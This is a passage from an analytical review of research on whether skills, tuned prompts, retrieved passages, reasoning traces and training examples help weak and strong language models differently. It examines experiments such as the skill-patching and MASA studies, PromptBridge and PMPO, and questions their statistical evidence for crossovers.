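Most of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the combined results are stronger evidence. The strong models solved 497 of 770 tasks without skills and 534 with the original skills, while the weak models solved 455 of 1,190 without skills and 413 with them. If the attempts are independent, each difference is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The strong models' gains are less surprising than the weak models' losses because Lan and colleagues deliberately started from skills that already helped a strong model.

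The effect also did not change steadily with capability. On spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest unassisted score of the five models and the largest gain, 10 points. GPT-5.4-mini's unassisted score was three times as high, but it lost 8.5 points.

To patch a skill, Lan and colleagues have the strong model attempt 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each. They keep the tasks it solves. The weak model attempts the same tasks with the same skill. The strong model then turns both records into lists of steps and labels each step by its role, such as preparing, checking or saving the result, and by its specific action.

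Next, the strong model compares the lists and looks for steps that the weak model left out, did less thoroughly, did in a different order or took by mistake. It groups the differences that recur across tasks and edits the skill to correct them. The weak model tries again with the edited skill, and the cycle repeats up to six times. The researchers keep whichever version scores highest on 30 separate validation tasks.

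GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly failed to check its spreadsheets properly. After the first round of edits to the instructions, it usually recalculated the workbook as told, but it often stopped there. On one task it confirmed only that the file existed, and on another it read cells D4 to G4 instead of D3 to G3. GPT-5.4 had reopened each workbook and read the cells relevant to the task. The next proposed edit therefore required GPT-4.1-mini to reopen the file and check several specific cells, including one that should not have changed.

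Models scored 4.7 to 23 points higher with the patched skills than with the original ones across all eight settings. They also scored higher than with no skill in every setting, but usually by a smaller margin. GPT-4.1-mini gained 33 points over no skill on spreadsheets, while the other seven gains ranged from 1.5 to 8.7 points. The smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer on 70 Treasury questions.

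Lan and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model omits steps a strong one supplies. To check this, they measured the difference between the two models' lists of steps on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The lists were usually most alike with the patched skill, as the explanation predicts. But in four of the six settings where the original skill lowered a weak model's score, it also made that model's steps more like the strong model's. On spreadsheets, the difference between GPT-5.4-mini's steps and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.23 to 0.11 while GPT-5.4-mini's score dropped. A weak model may copy a strong model's procedure but carry it out badly, as Qwen3.5-9B did with the more complicated edits in Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment.

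### Why the strong model improved too

Lan and colleagues also gave the patched spreadsheet skills to GPT-5.4. It had scored 67.5 percent with the original skill. With the skill patched for GPT-4.1-mini it scored 76.5 percent, and with the one patched for GPT-5.4-mini it scored 81.3 percent. These gains are about 2.0 and 3.2 standard errors from zero if each score comes from 200 independent attempts. (The second score isn't a whole number of tasks out of 200, so it may be an average of several runs.)

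The weak models and the strong one therefore all did better with a patched skill than with the original. We would expect the opposite if patching mainly fitted the text to a weak model's peculiarities. The result also goes against the advice to give strong models less text, because the patched skill is much longer, with one new step of more than 400 words.

Lan and colleagues suggest that explicit steps help both weak and strong models. A weak model may always skip a check that a strong model performs only sometimes, so including the check in the instructions makes both more reliable.

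Alternatively, tuning on tasks from the same benchmark may have added information that any model could use. The edits made for GPT-5.4-mini partly support this reading. The original skill required agents to always write formulas and never calculated values, whereas the patched one allows fixed values when the task calls for them. The patched skill also includes a warning against overwriting sheets with names like "Desired Results" or "Template", a formula for averaging the latest few entries in a row with gaps, and a method for adding up codes such as A2 and B1 by their letter. GPT-5.4 could benefit from all of this even if it never missed a step.

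EvoSkill, a rival method, rewrites a skill by studying only the weak model's failures, without seeing how a strong model solved the tasks. It improved on the original skill in all eight settings, by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 12.8 for Lan and colleagues' method. By this estimate, about three fifths of the gain was available without comparing strong and weak runs.

The added information was also useful outside the original benchmark. Lan and colleagues tested the patched spreadsheet skills on 250 questions about tables from another collection, which the agent answers by writing in a spreadsheet cell. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 44.4 to 69.2 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 75.6 to 77.6 percent, a gain of only half a standard error.

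A tester could tell the two readings apart by patching the skill from GPT-5.4's own failures, with the same number of rounds. If GPT-5.4 gained just as much, the comparison with a weak model would have had no special benefit. Under either reading, much of the improvement comes from the text itself and carries over to other models that receive it. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement is specific to one model, because it never tested either of the two weak GPT models with the other's patched skills.

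### A separate skill library for each model

After finding that models did best with different levels of detail, Yu and colleagues built MASA (Model-Aware Skill Alignment), which searches for a different skill library for each model. A stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrites the skills using a short description of the receiving model, including its size, training, advertised strengths and the weaknesses it showed in preliminary runs.

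The search starts from one shared library and has two stages. In the first, the receiver attempts every kind of task, and the teacher uses the failures to rewrite the general skills. MASA keeps the new version only if it gets a higher reward, which is the success rate minus a penalty for actions that change nothing. This stage ends after ten rounds, or after three in a row without improvement.

The second stage keeps those general skills and searches for the best skills for each kind of task. Because several approaches may work, MASA usually builds on versions that have done well but sometimes returns to one it has explored less.

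Yu and colleagues tested the results on four Qwen3 models in the simulated house and in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates. "One rewrite" means the teacher adapted the shared library once, using the description of the receiver but no search.

| Environment | Model | No skill | Shared library | One rewrite | MASA |
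|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| House | 8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| House | 14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| House | 32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |
| Shop | 4B | 23.0 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| Shop | 8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 28.6 |
| Shop | 14B | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.2 |
| Shop | 32B | 6.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 34.6 |

MASA beat the shared library by 11 to 33 points on household tasks and by 7 to 28 points on shopping tasks. On questions that required a web search, where the shared library already worked fairly well, MASA beat it by only 0.5 to 2.8 points on average.

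These figures compare tuned libraries with an untuned one. To measure the benefit of a separate library for each model, Yu and colleagues would have needed to search equally hard for a single library that suited all four models. The column for one rewrite suggests that the search mattered more than the description. Adapting the library to the description alone added 2 to 7 points in the house, but made almost no difference or lowered the score in the shop.

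Without skills, the smallest model did best in the shop. The 4B model succeeded on 23.0 percent of tasks and the 14B model on 2.8 percent. The 14B model wrote out its reasoning before 97 percent of its actions, while the 4B model never did. Yu and colleagues think the larger models used up their limited steps deliberating.

MASA's general skills seem to have corrected this. Replacing them with general skills that the teacher wrote in one attempt lowered the three larger models' scores to between 7 and 10 percent, but lowered the 4B model's only from 26.4 to 23.4 percent. The larger models therefore benefited much more from the tuned general skills, but the 4B model benefited too, so this isn't a crossover.

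#### Opposite rules for choosing a colour

MASA's libraries give contradictory advice about colours. A shopping task may ask for a green product when the shop lists colours under names such as "e-green" or "d01green". Paraphrased, the tuned skills are:

The 4B model is instructed to choose a colour only if its name matches exactly, and otherwise to leave the product immediately. The 8B model is instructed to choose an exact match if there is one, and otherwise to choose the closest colour and buy the product anyway. The 14B model is instructed to look at the options once and go straight back to the search if there is no exact match. The 32B model is instructed to accept a colour if either the name it needs or the option's name contains the other, and to take the closest if several fit.

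Yu and colleagues trace each rule to a different habit. The 4B model guessed at similar colours, the 8B model gave up on products too easily, the 14B model wasted steps deliberating, and the 32B model misread coded names. If these accounts are right, each rule counters an error specific to the model that receives it. An ideal model would need only the rule that best fits the shop's scoring.

The 8B model's rule is meant to earn partial credit for near matches, and the scores are consistent with that. With their tuned libraries, the two smallest models succeeded about equally often, but the 8B model had a higher average score when near matches counted (60.1 versus 49.1).

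The rules could also differ by chance, since the teacher wrote each one in a separate search. Repeating the search for the 8B model would test whether the result is again a lenient rule. The rules for the 4B and 14B models are nearly the same, so the four rules amount to three strategies.

Yu and colleagues never tested a model with another model's tuned skills, for example by giving the strict rule to the 8B model and the lenient one to the 4B model. MASA's gains therefore show that tuning helped each model, but not that the models needed different libraries, because the 32B model's library might have been the best one for all four.

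The study comes closest to answering this with a test of a small model that Yu and colleagues trained to rewrite skills in one pass. Its input is the skills, the task and a description of the receiver. When they removed the description, success rates fell on three kinds of household task that they had left out of its training, which suggests that knowing the receiver helped. But the three kinds cover only 68 tasks, and they didn't try removing the description from the search itself.

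### When models swap tuned prompts

Researchers were tuning prompts to individual models before agent skills existed. In *MAPO* (2024, first published in 2023), Chen, Wen and colleagues adapted prompts for three early open models, BLOOM, GPT-J and LLaMA. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 rewordings of each prompt, found the one that gave each model its best output, and used these choices to train a separate prompt rewriter for each model. Scores rose for all three models on all nine datasets.

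Their initial argument for separate prompts was that the three models scored very differently on the same prompts, but this doesn't show that the models rank prompts differently. The main results have the same limitation as MASA's because they compare each model's tuned prompts with the originals, not with prompts tuned for another model.

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned one prompt for GPT-5 and another for Llama-3.1-70B on HumanEval's 164 problems, then gave both prompts to both models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

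| Receiver | Prompt tuned for GPT-5 | Prompt tuned for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.39 | 96.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.70 | 79.47 |

Each model did better with its own prompt, so this is a crossover if the differences are real. Llama's difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, but GPT-5's is only four problems. If the two prompts were equally good for GPT-5 and gave different results on just those four problems, its own prompt would do better on all four by luck 1 time in 16. Wang and colleagues also tuned each prompt on 50 questions, apparently from HumanEval itself. That gives each model an advantage with its own prompt on nearly a third of the test, which could easily account for four problems.

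Llama scored 68.70 percent with both the default prompt and GPT-5's prompt, so switching to GPT-5's prompt neither helped nor harmed its score.

PromptBridge converts a prompt written for one model into a prompt for another. Wang and colleagues tuned prompts for both models on 54 sets of practice problems and had GPT-5 summarise how the two models' prompts differed. GPT-5 then used that summary to convert a prompt for a new task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, o3 solved 32.0 percent with the default prompt, 33.4 percent with a prompt tuned for o4-mini, and 46.0 percent after PromptBridge converted that prompt.

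That improvement is about four standard errors, far too large to be chance. It is less clear whether it came from fitting the prompt to o3, because Wang and colleagues don't report how o4-mini performs with the converted prompt. One converted prompt they print, for o3 on programming problems, is mostly sound general advice that might help many models, such as using the exact function name, returning only code and handling empty inputs.

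#### Larger swaps

*PMPO* (2025) describes swapping tuned prompts between models of several sizes. The task was to decide whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers with its own tuned prompt and with prompts tuned for two of the other models.

| Receiver | Own prompt | DeepSeek-1.5B's prompt | Qwen2.5-32B's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
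| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 77.2 | 77.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 79.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.6 |

DeepSeek-1.5B scored 18.8 points lower with the 32B model's prompt than with its own, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.8 points higher with the 32B model's prompt than with DeepSeek's. The scores imply a test of 250 questions, so these differences are 4.6 and 2.0 standard errors from zero. The Gail–Simon test, which checks whether an effect reverses direction between groups, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for these two models alone but about 0.09 for all four models that received the prompts.

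*PMPO* attributes the small model's loss to complex or wordy instructions, which would fit the simulated-house results. The scores don't support its further conclusion that prompts consistently work best on the model they were tuned for. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompts tuned for either of the two larger models than with its own, and Qwen2.5-0.5B did as well with the 32B model's prompts as with its own.

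*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 559 chess puzzles. The researchers tuned prompts for seven models, starting from a single sentence asking for the best move, then tested each prompt on seven other models. In 31 of these 49 pairings, the model scored higher than with the original sentence. It scored lower in 16 and the same in two.

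Jev 1.13 is a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves. The prompt tuned for it improved all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, more than any method of tuning a prompt for DeepSeek itself had achieved on average. The prompt tuned for a model is therefore not always the best one for it, probably because the search for a better prompt is imperfect.

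The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, had the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven. Those five did better with Jev's prompt, while Flash Lite did better with its own, since the best tuning method raised Flash Lite's score by an average of 7.6 points. This looks like a crossover, with a large difference for Flash Lite.

Some of the advantage each model gets from its own prompt is due to selection, because Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its score on the test puzzles. But selection can't explain why Flash Lite's prompt harmed other models. The error bars reflect variation between repeated runs but not the choice of puzzles, so some of the smaller losses may not recur on a new set.

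*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among 11 models on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. On average, using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with a model's usual prompt. But in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned for a mid-tier Flash model raised a more capable Pro model's score from 72.5 to 80 percent on a bracket-matching task. Those instructions spelled out a concrete procedure, which may suit any model able to follow it.

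The type of instruction may explain some of these differences. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes moving prompts between several model families on a large set of labelled examples. Instructions about what to do carried over reliably, while rules about output format often needed adapting. Format can decide the score even when the reasoning is sound, as in the chess test, where a correct move in the wrong format counted as a failure. A developer who changes models should probably check the formatting rules before rewriting the advice.

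## Retrieved passages and reasoning traces

A retrieved passage gives a model facts, and a chain of thought written by another model gives it part or all of a worked solution, whereas skills and prompts mostly give instructions on how to work. Passages and chains of thought can both be more useful to one model than to another, because models differ in what they have already learned and in their reading comprehension.

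### When a passage counts as useful

Systems that look up text before answering a question usually rank passages by how closely they match its topic. Zhang and colleagues instead label passages separately for each model. The model answers the question alone, then again with one passage. They count the passage as useful to that model if the first answer is wrong and the second is right. An answer is right if it contains the expected words. A model that answers correctly alone therefore has no useful passages for that question.

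Zhang and colleagues argue that a passage is useful only if the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer, the passage is relevant to the question, and the model can understand it. Relevance is the same for every model, but knowledge and understanding vary, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends on the model as well as the passage.

Differences in knowledge can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier debugging example, and they also complicate the labelling. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. A model that knows neither who directed the film nor where that person was born may need two passages, and each would count as useless to it if labelled alone. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using three sets of questions that a single passage can usually answer.

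The models were Llama3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each question, the candidates were the 20 passages that a search system ranked highest, plus any that human annotators had marked relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of 2,837 real Google searches.

| Model | No passage | Top 20 | Top 20 and human-chosen | Human-chosen only | Model's own useful passages |
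|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 64.1 | 67.4 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

Each model did 9 to 11 points better with its own useful passages than with the ones people chose. The advantage was 6 to 8 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 5 to 7 points on factual questions from MS MARCO, which come from Bing searches.

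Every model was given the same texts in the first four columns, so those columns allow a fair test for crossovers. All four models rank the texts in the same order on Natural Questions, and they also agree with each other on MS MARCO. They disagree only on TriviaQA, where Llama scored 0.9 points higher with the human-chosen passages alone than with the larger collection, while Qwen3-8B scored 1.1 points lower. The Gail–Simon test for a reversal gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the four models, so this disagreement could easily be chance.

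### Borrowing another model's passages

Zhang and colleagues then gave each model the passages that were useful to another. Every model did best with its own passages, usually second best with the human-chosen ones, and worst with another model's. They conclude that useful passages don't transfer between models. For any two models this looks like a crossover, since each does better with its own passages than with the other's.

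The labelling method favours this result. A passage enters a model's useful set because the model answered a question correctly with it, and the model is then tested on the same question. A model given another model's set also gets no passage for any question the other model could answer without one, even if the model receiving the set can't.

An invented example shows how large the combined effect can be. Two models are equally good, and each question comes with one passage. Either model has a 30 percent chance of answering correctly alone and a 50 percent chance with the passage. Luck decides which questions each model gets right, so no passage suits one model better than the other. Out of 100 questions, the expected scores are:

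- *Own useful passages:* 65. The model answers 30 questions alone, and the passage corrects half of the other 70.
- *The passage on every question:* 50.
- *Borrowed useful passages:* 37. The lender has useful passages for 35 questions, and the borrower gets half of those right (17.5). On the other 65 it has no passage and gets 30 percent right (19.5).

If models erred purely by luck, each would still do best with its own passages, second best with passages chosen for everyone and worst with passages borrowed from another model. Zhang and colleagues found the same order, so their result is not by itself evidence that different models need different passages. Real models don't err purely by luck, so some of the difference may be genuine. A tester could check this by labelling passages with one wording of each question and testing them with another, and by also giving the borrowing model passages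 on questions the lending model can already answer.

Similar doubts apply to the finding that Qwen models did worse with Llama's useful passages than with each other's. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models in one family need similar information. But on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Llama could answer more questions alone than any of the Qwen models, so there were more questions for which it had no useful passages to give them. This can't be the whole explanation on MS MARCO, where Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B could answer slightly more questions alone than Llama.

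Other results suggest that much of a passage's usefulness is general. In the individual cases Zhang and colleagues examined, about 90 percent of the passages in a model's useful set were good for the question in general. They think the annotators would have marked these too if they had seen them. The human-chosen passages were also a good second choice for every model, although nobody had picked them for a particular model. Part of the human-chosen passages' lead over borrowed ones is due to the missing passages, as in the example.

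Passages that the models picked without seeing the expected answers provide a fairer test of borrowing. Each model read the 20 search results and chose the ones it judged useful and new to it. When the models swapped selections, they mostly did slightly better with those of a stronger model, with some exceptions on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Llama, for example, improved when it used passages selected by Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B instead of its own. If each model needed different passages and could recognise them, it should have done best with its own selection.

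The models were poor at identifying which passages would help them, though. On Natural Questions, when none of the passages was useful to a model by the study's definition, it correctly rejected them all less than 2 percent of the time. The models therefore probably selected passages more for relevance, the part of usefulness that all models share, than for gaps in their own knowledge. Selecting passages this way raised the average score over six sets of questions by only 0.4 to 1.1 points compared with using all 20. When the researchers used the expected answers to pick each model's useful passages from the same 20, scores on Natural Questions rose by 14 to 18 points.

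### Passages a model can't use

Only about half of the passages that people chose for Natural Questions and MS MARCO were useful to any given model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at questions that a model couldn't answer alone but could answer with at least one passage. Because the model didn't already know the answers to these questions, prior knowledge couldn't explain why some passages didn't help. They suspected that the models had trouble understanding some of the passages.

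Their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the words of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Human-chosen passages that were useful to a model had lower perplexity for that model than those that weren't. This difference was clearest on Natural Questions and less distinct on MS MARCO, where few human-chosen passages were left out of the useful sets. On every set of questions, the question and passage together had lower perplexity when the passage was useful. Within the Qwen family, the more capable models also had lower perplexity.

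This fits the idea of usable information, in which a limited reader can't extract everything a text contains. But perplexity doesn't measure comprehension directly. A passage that closely matches the question is easier to predict once the model has read the question, so low perplexity may partly reflect relevance. A better test would be to rewrite the difficult passages in plainer words, keeping the facts the same, and see whether they become useful.

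Very small models have trouble with comprehension. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and gave them passages guaranteed to contain the answer. On questions they couldn't answer alone, the models with fewer than 7 billion parameters still failed 85 to 100 percent of the time. A stronger model that can use such passages will gain more from them, but unequal gains alone don't show that the most useful guidance differs between the two models.

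Passages can also make a model miss questions it would answer correctly without them. Given the top 20 passages, Qwen3-32B correctly answered only 89 percent of the Natural Questions items it had gotten right alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models rely on the supplied text even when their own knowledge is sufficient. As in Hakim's test of short answers, the choice of questions exaggerates the effect, because the model's score on questions it had already gotten right could only fall. Across all of Natural Questions, the same passages raised the model's score by 30 points.

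### Reasoning written by another model

A reasoning trace is more complete help than a passage, since it can lead a model all the way to an answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning leads others to the same answer. They used five open models and 100 MedCalc-Bench questions, each asking for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Each model wrote out its reasoning, another model deleted any sentence that stated the answer, and the remaining text replaced the other models' own reasoning.

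Sharing reasoning made the models agree more often. On the medical questions, two models gave the same answer 25 percent of the time in the baseline condition and as much as 66 percent of the time when they shared a trace. On a second test, where a model has to work out the rule behind five examples, agreement rose from 54 to 62 percent.

Some of the shared answers were wrong, so agreement doesn't show that a trace is useful. Pal and colleagues trained two small models further on the medical questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreement among the five readers of its reasoning rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement rose from 25 to 46 percent and accuracy from 25 to 44 percent. Scoring traces by agreement would have counted both models as improved.

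The five original models' accuracy on the medical questions shows which reasoning helped. In the table, each row is a source of reasoning and each column is a model that read it.

| Source of reasoning | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
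| GPT-OSS-20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO-32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

OpenThinker's reasoning raised Nemotron's score from 10 to 21 percent and lowered GPT-OSS's from 45 to 26 percent. It helped the two models with the lowest unassisted scores and harmed the other three, so whether to use this reasoning at all depends on the model's strength. This reversal is suggestive but not established, because the Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the five models, assuming their scores are independent.

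The explanation seems to be that models that read OpenThinker's reasoning mostly ended up about as accurate as OpenThinker. It answers 24 percent of the questions correctly with its own reasoning, and the models that read that reasoning all scored between 21 and 26 percent. This is an improvement for a weaker model and a loss for a stronger one.

The scores show much less sign of a crossover between different writers. Every reader did better with reasoning from any of the three largest models than with reasoning from either of the two smallest. The largest apparent reversal is between the two smallest writers. OpenThinker scored 9 points higher with its own reasoning than with Nemotron's, while DAPO scored 9 points lower with OpenThinker's reasoning than with Nemotron's. Each difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. When the 25 scores with reasoning are split into separate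 effects, as in the tables of skills, the writer accounts for 66 percent of the variation, the reader for 20 percent and the interaction for 14 percent. That interaction is no larger than chance would produce with 100 independent questions per score.

The smallest model also relied heavily on stated answers. Nemotron scored 39 percent when Pal and colleagues left the answers in GPT-OSS's reasoning and 26 percent when they removed them. The drop was 7 points for reasoning by each of the two 32-billion-parameter models. A trace can therefore appear to help a weak model a lot because the model copies its conclusion.

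Copying may explain much of the results of a similar experiment that left the answers in the reasoning. In *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, Khalafyan (2025) had Qwen3 models of five sizes write reasoning for 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test. Each model then read every other model's reasoning and replied with only a letter. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.2 percent with the 14B model's reasoning, close to the 14B model's 59.2 percent with its own. The 14B model scored only 20.5 percent with the smallest model's reasoning, worse than guessing among four options.

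The five writers ranked in the same order, from largest to smallest, for all five readers, so there was no crossover. The writer accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in scores, and the interaction between writer and reader for less than 1 percent. But a reader that copied the final letter would produce the same pattern whether or not it understood the reasoning. Khalafyan also reports no scores for readers that weren't given reasoning, so we can't tell which models gained from it.

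### Correct reasoning that leaves out steps

Strong models' reasoning has an advantage in these experiments because it reaches the right answer more often. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, removed this advantage by using only problems that all their reasoning models had solved. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They cut off each trace at many points, gave the partial traces to weak models, and averaged those models' accuracy across the cut-off points. A trace therefore scored well if it helped weak models solve the problem early, before it stated the answer.

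Among the 12 models that wrote traces, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how much the traces helped weak models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but its traces ranked 11th for helpfulness. Traces by Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked second, although that model was only 58 percent accurate. Longer traces tended to help more, but the ranking stayed fairly similar after adjusting for length. It also stayed fairly similar after excluding every partial trace that already contained the answer.

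Correct reasoning can thus be less useful to a weak model when a strong model wrote it, perhaps because the strong model skips steps. A crossover would also require that reasoning to be more useful to strong readers, which this result alone doesn't show. The ranking of writers was nearly the same for both of the main weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Roytburg and colleagues also tried several stronger readers on some of the problems, and their rankings correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. At the lower end of that range, some pairs of writers could be ranked in the opposite order. But the results mostly support a shared ranking, at least when scores are averaged over many traces.

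*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models could reuse very compact reasoning with almost no loss, while weaker models sometimes failed to give the answer even when the reasoning stated it. *CoT-X* (2025) similarly reports that larger models made better use of compressed reasoning. In both papers the more capable models gained more, as the theory of limited readers predicts.

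A weak model can benefit from reasoning that it could not have produced itself. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening part of a stronger model's trace, and the small model solved additional competition problems with as little as 20 percent of the text. Traces from the larger Qwen3-32B helped most, but so did those from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from another company and reasons in a very different style, to a lesser degree. *CoT-X* found that reasoning transfers best within a model family but remains useful across families.

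### Drafts passed in both directions

Models can also receive another model's finished answer and try to improve it. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) had a weak and a strong model revise each other's drafts. To isolate the effect of a draft's content, they compared it with a placeholder that had the same format but contained nothing about the problem, and kept the reviser's instructions otherwise identical.

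The test used two pairs of models. In pair 1, the weak model was Gemini Flash Lite and the strong one was GPT-5-mini. In pair 2, the weak model was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was Gemini Flash. The table shows how many points a real draft added compared with the placeholder on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (a harder set of expert questions), and programming problems.

| Test | Pair | Strong model revises weak draft | Weak model revises strong draft |
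|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | +4.5 | +14.6 |
| GPQA | 2 | −3.0 | +26.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2 | −2.4 | +12.0 |
| Programming | 1 | −3.1 | +3.2 |
| Programming | 2 | −7.9 | +25.1 |

Drafts from the weak models did not significantly affect the strong models' answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they significantly lowered the strong models' programming scores. Drafts from the strong models raised the weak models' scores in all six cases, although the gain for pair 1 on Humanity's Last Exam could be due to chance.

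On programming, the weak draft was harmful only in comparison with the placeholder. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1 percent of the problems when it got only the question, 87.0 percent when it revised the placeholder and 83.9 percent when it revised a weak draft. The request to revise something added 25.9 points, far more than the 3.1 points lost to the weak draft. Gain is defined relative to the question alone, and by that measure the request and the weak draft together added 22.8 points, so this isn't negative transfer.

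The weak models also didn't make full use of good drafts. On GPQA, 89.9 percent of Gemini Flash's drafts gave the correct letter. GPT-4o-mini could have matched that score by copying them, but it scored 57.6 percent after revising them, so it must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini Flash Lite came closer to matching GPT-5-mini's drafts, scoring 72.2 percent when 77.3 percent of the drafts were correct.

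Each model revised only its partner's drafts, so neither received both a weak draft and a strong one. Reversing the roles therefore doesn't show a crossover, since all the results could hold even if strong drafts were better for both models. To test for a crossover, Ning and colleagues would also need each model to revise its own drafts under the same instructions.

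## Training examples for small and large students

A model can also learn from an artefact before the test instead of reading it during the test. In *fine-tuning*, a developer continues a model's training on chosen examples, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model predicts each token of a solution, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token more probable. If another model wrote the solutions, researchers call that model the *teacher* and the model being trained the *student*. They then test the student on new problems without solutions in its input.

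### Long and short solutions

Reasoning models write long solutions, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. Other models write shorter solutions that go more directly to the answer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on each kind. They found a crossover, in which students with up to 3 billion parameters did better after training on short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better after training on long ones. The smaller models in the simulated house also did better with shorter skills, although they read the skills while doing the task instead of training on them.

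Long solutions contain false starts and checks as well as more detailed steps, so the experiment tests two styles of reasoning more than two levels of detail. Some individual scores are also uncertain because the tests included small sets of questions from the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions and each model answered only once, so the change of direction across ten students is better evidence than any one score.

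As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed the two kinds, with long solutions as 20 percent of the examples. Small students did better with the mixture than with either kind alone, so they could evidently learn from long solutions in small amounts.

The number of examples matters too. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. With 8,000 examples, even the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 50 to 45 percent on three mathematics tests. With 32,000, it reached 66 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly exceeded its original score. Two smaller models never recovered. After 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B had dropped from 14 to 11 percent and Gemma-3-1B from 24 to 15.

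The 14B model's early drop in performance is consistent with the finding that large students do better with long solutions. Luo and colleagues compared training on long solutions with no training at all, whereas Li and colleagues compared it with training on short solutions. A student could get worse with both but less so with long solutions. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat 3 billion parameters as a fixed boundary, because Li and colleagues used only about 8,000 examples.

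Luo and colleagues think students copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included some reconsideration rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's average answer grew from roughly 600 tokens to 3,600 and its accuracy fell sharply, with each extra step giving it another chance to make a mistake.

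*CoT-Valve* (2025) found a similar effect in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model scored 52.7 percent after training on a reasoning model's solutions, and 55.5 percent with a method that produced answers about a third as long. The advantage disappeared on harder problems. In one comparison, solutions of intermediate length worked best. Training on solutions averaging 280 tokens gave 57.0 percent, against 43.8 percent for 116 tokens and 52.5 percent for 497.

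### Stronger and weaker teachers

*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) reported that answers from larger models did not necessarily train a student better than answers from smaller models in the same family. It called this the Larger Models' Paradox and proposed adjusting a teacher's quality score for how compatible its answers are with the student.

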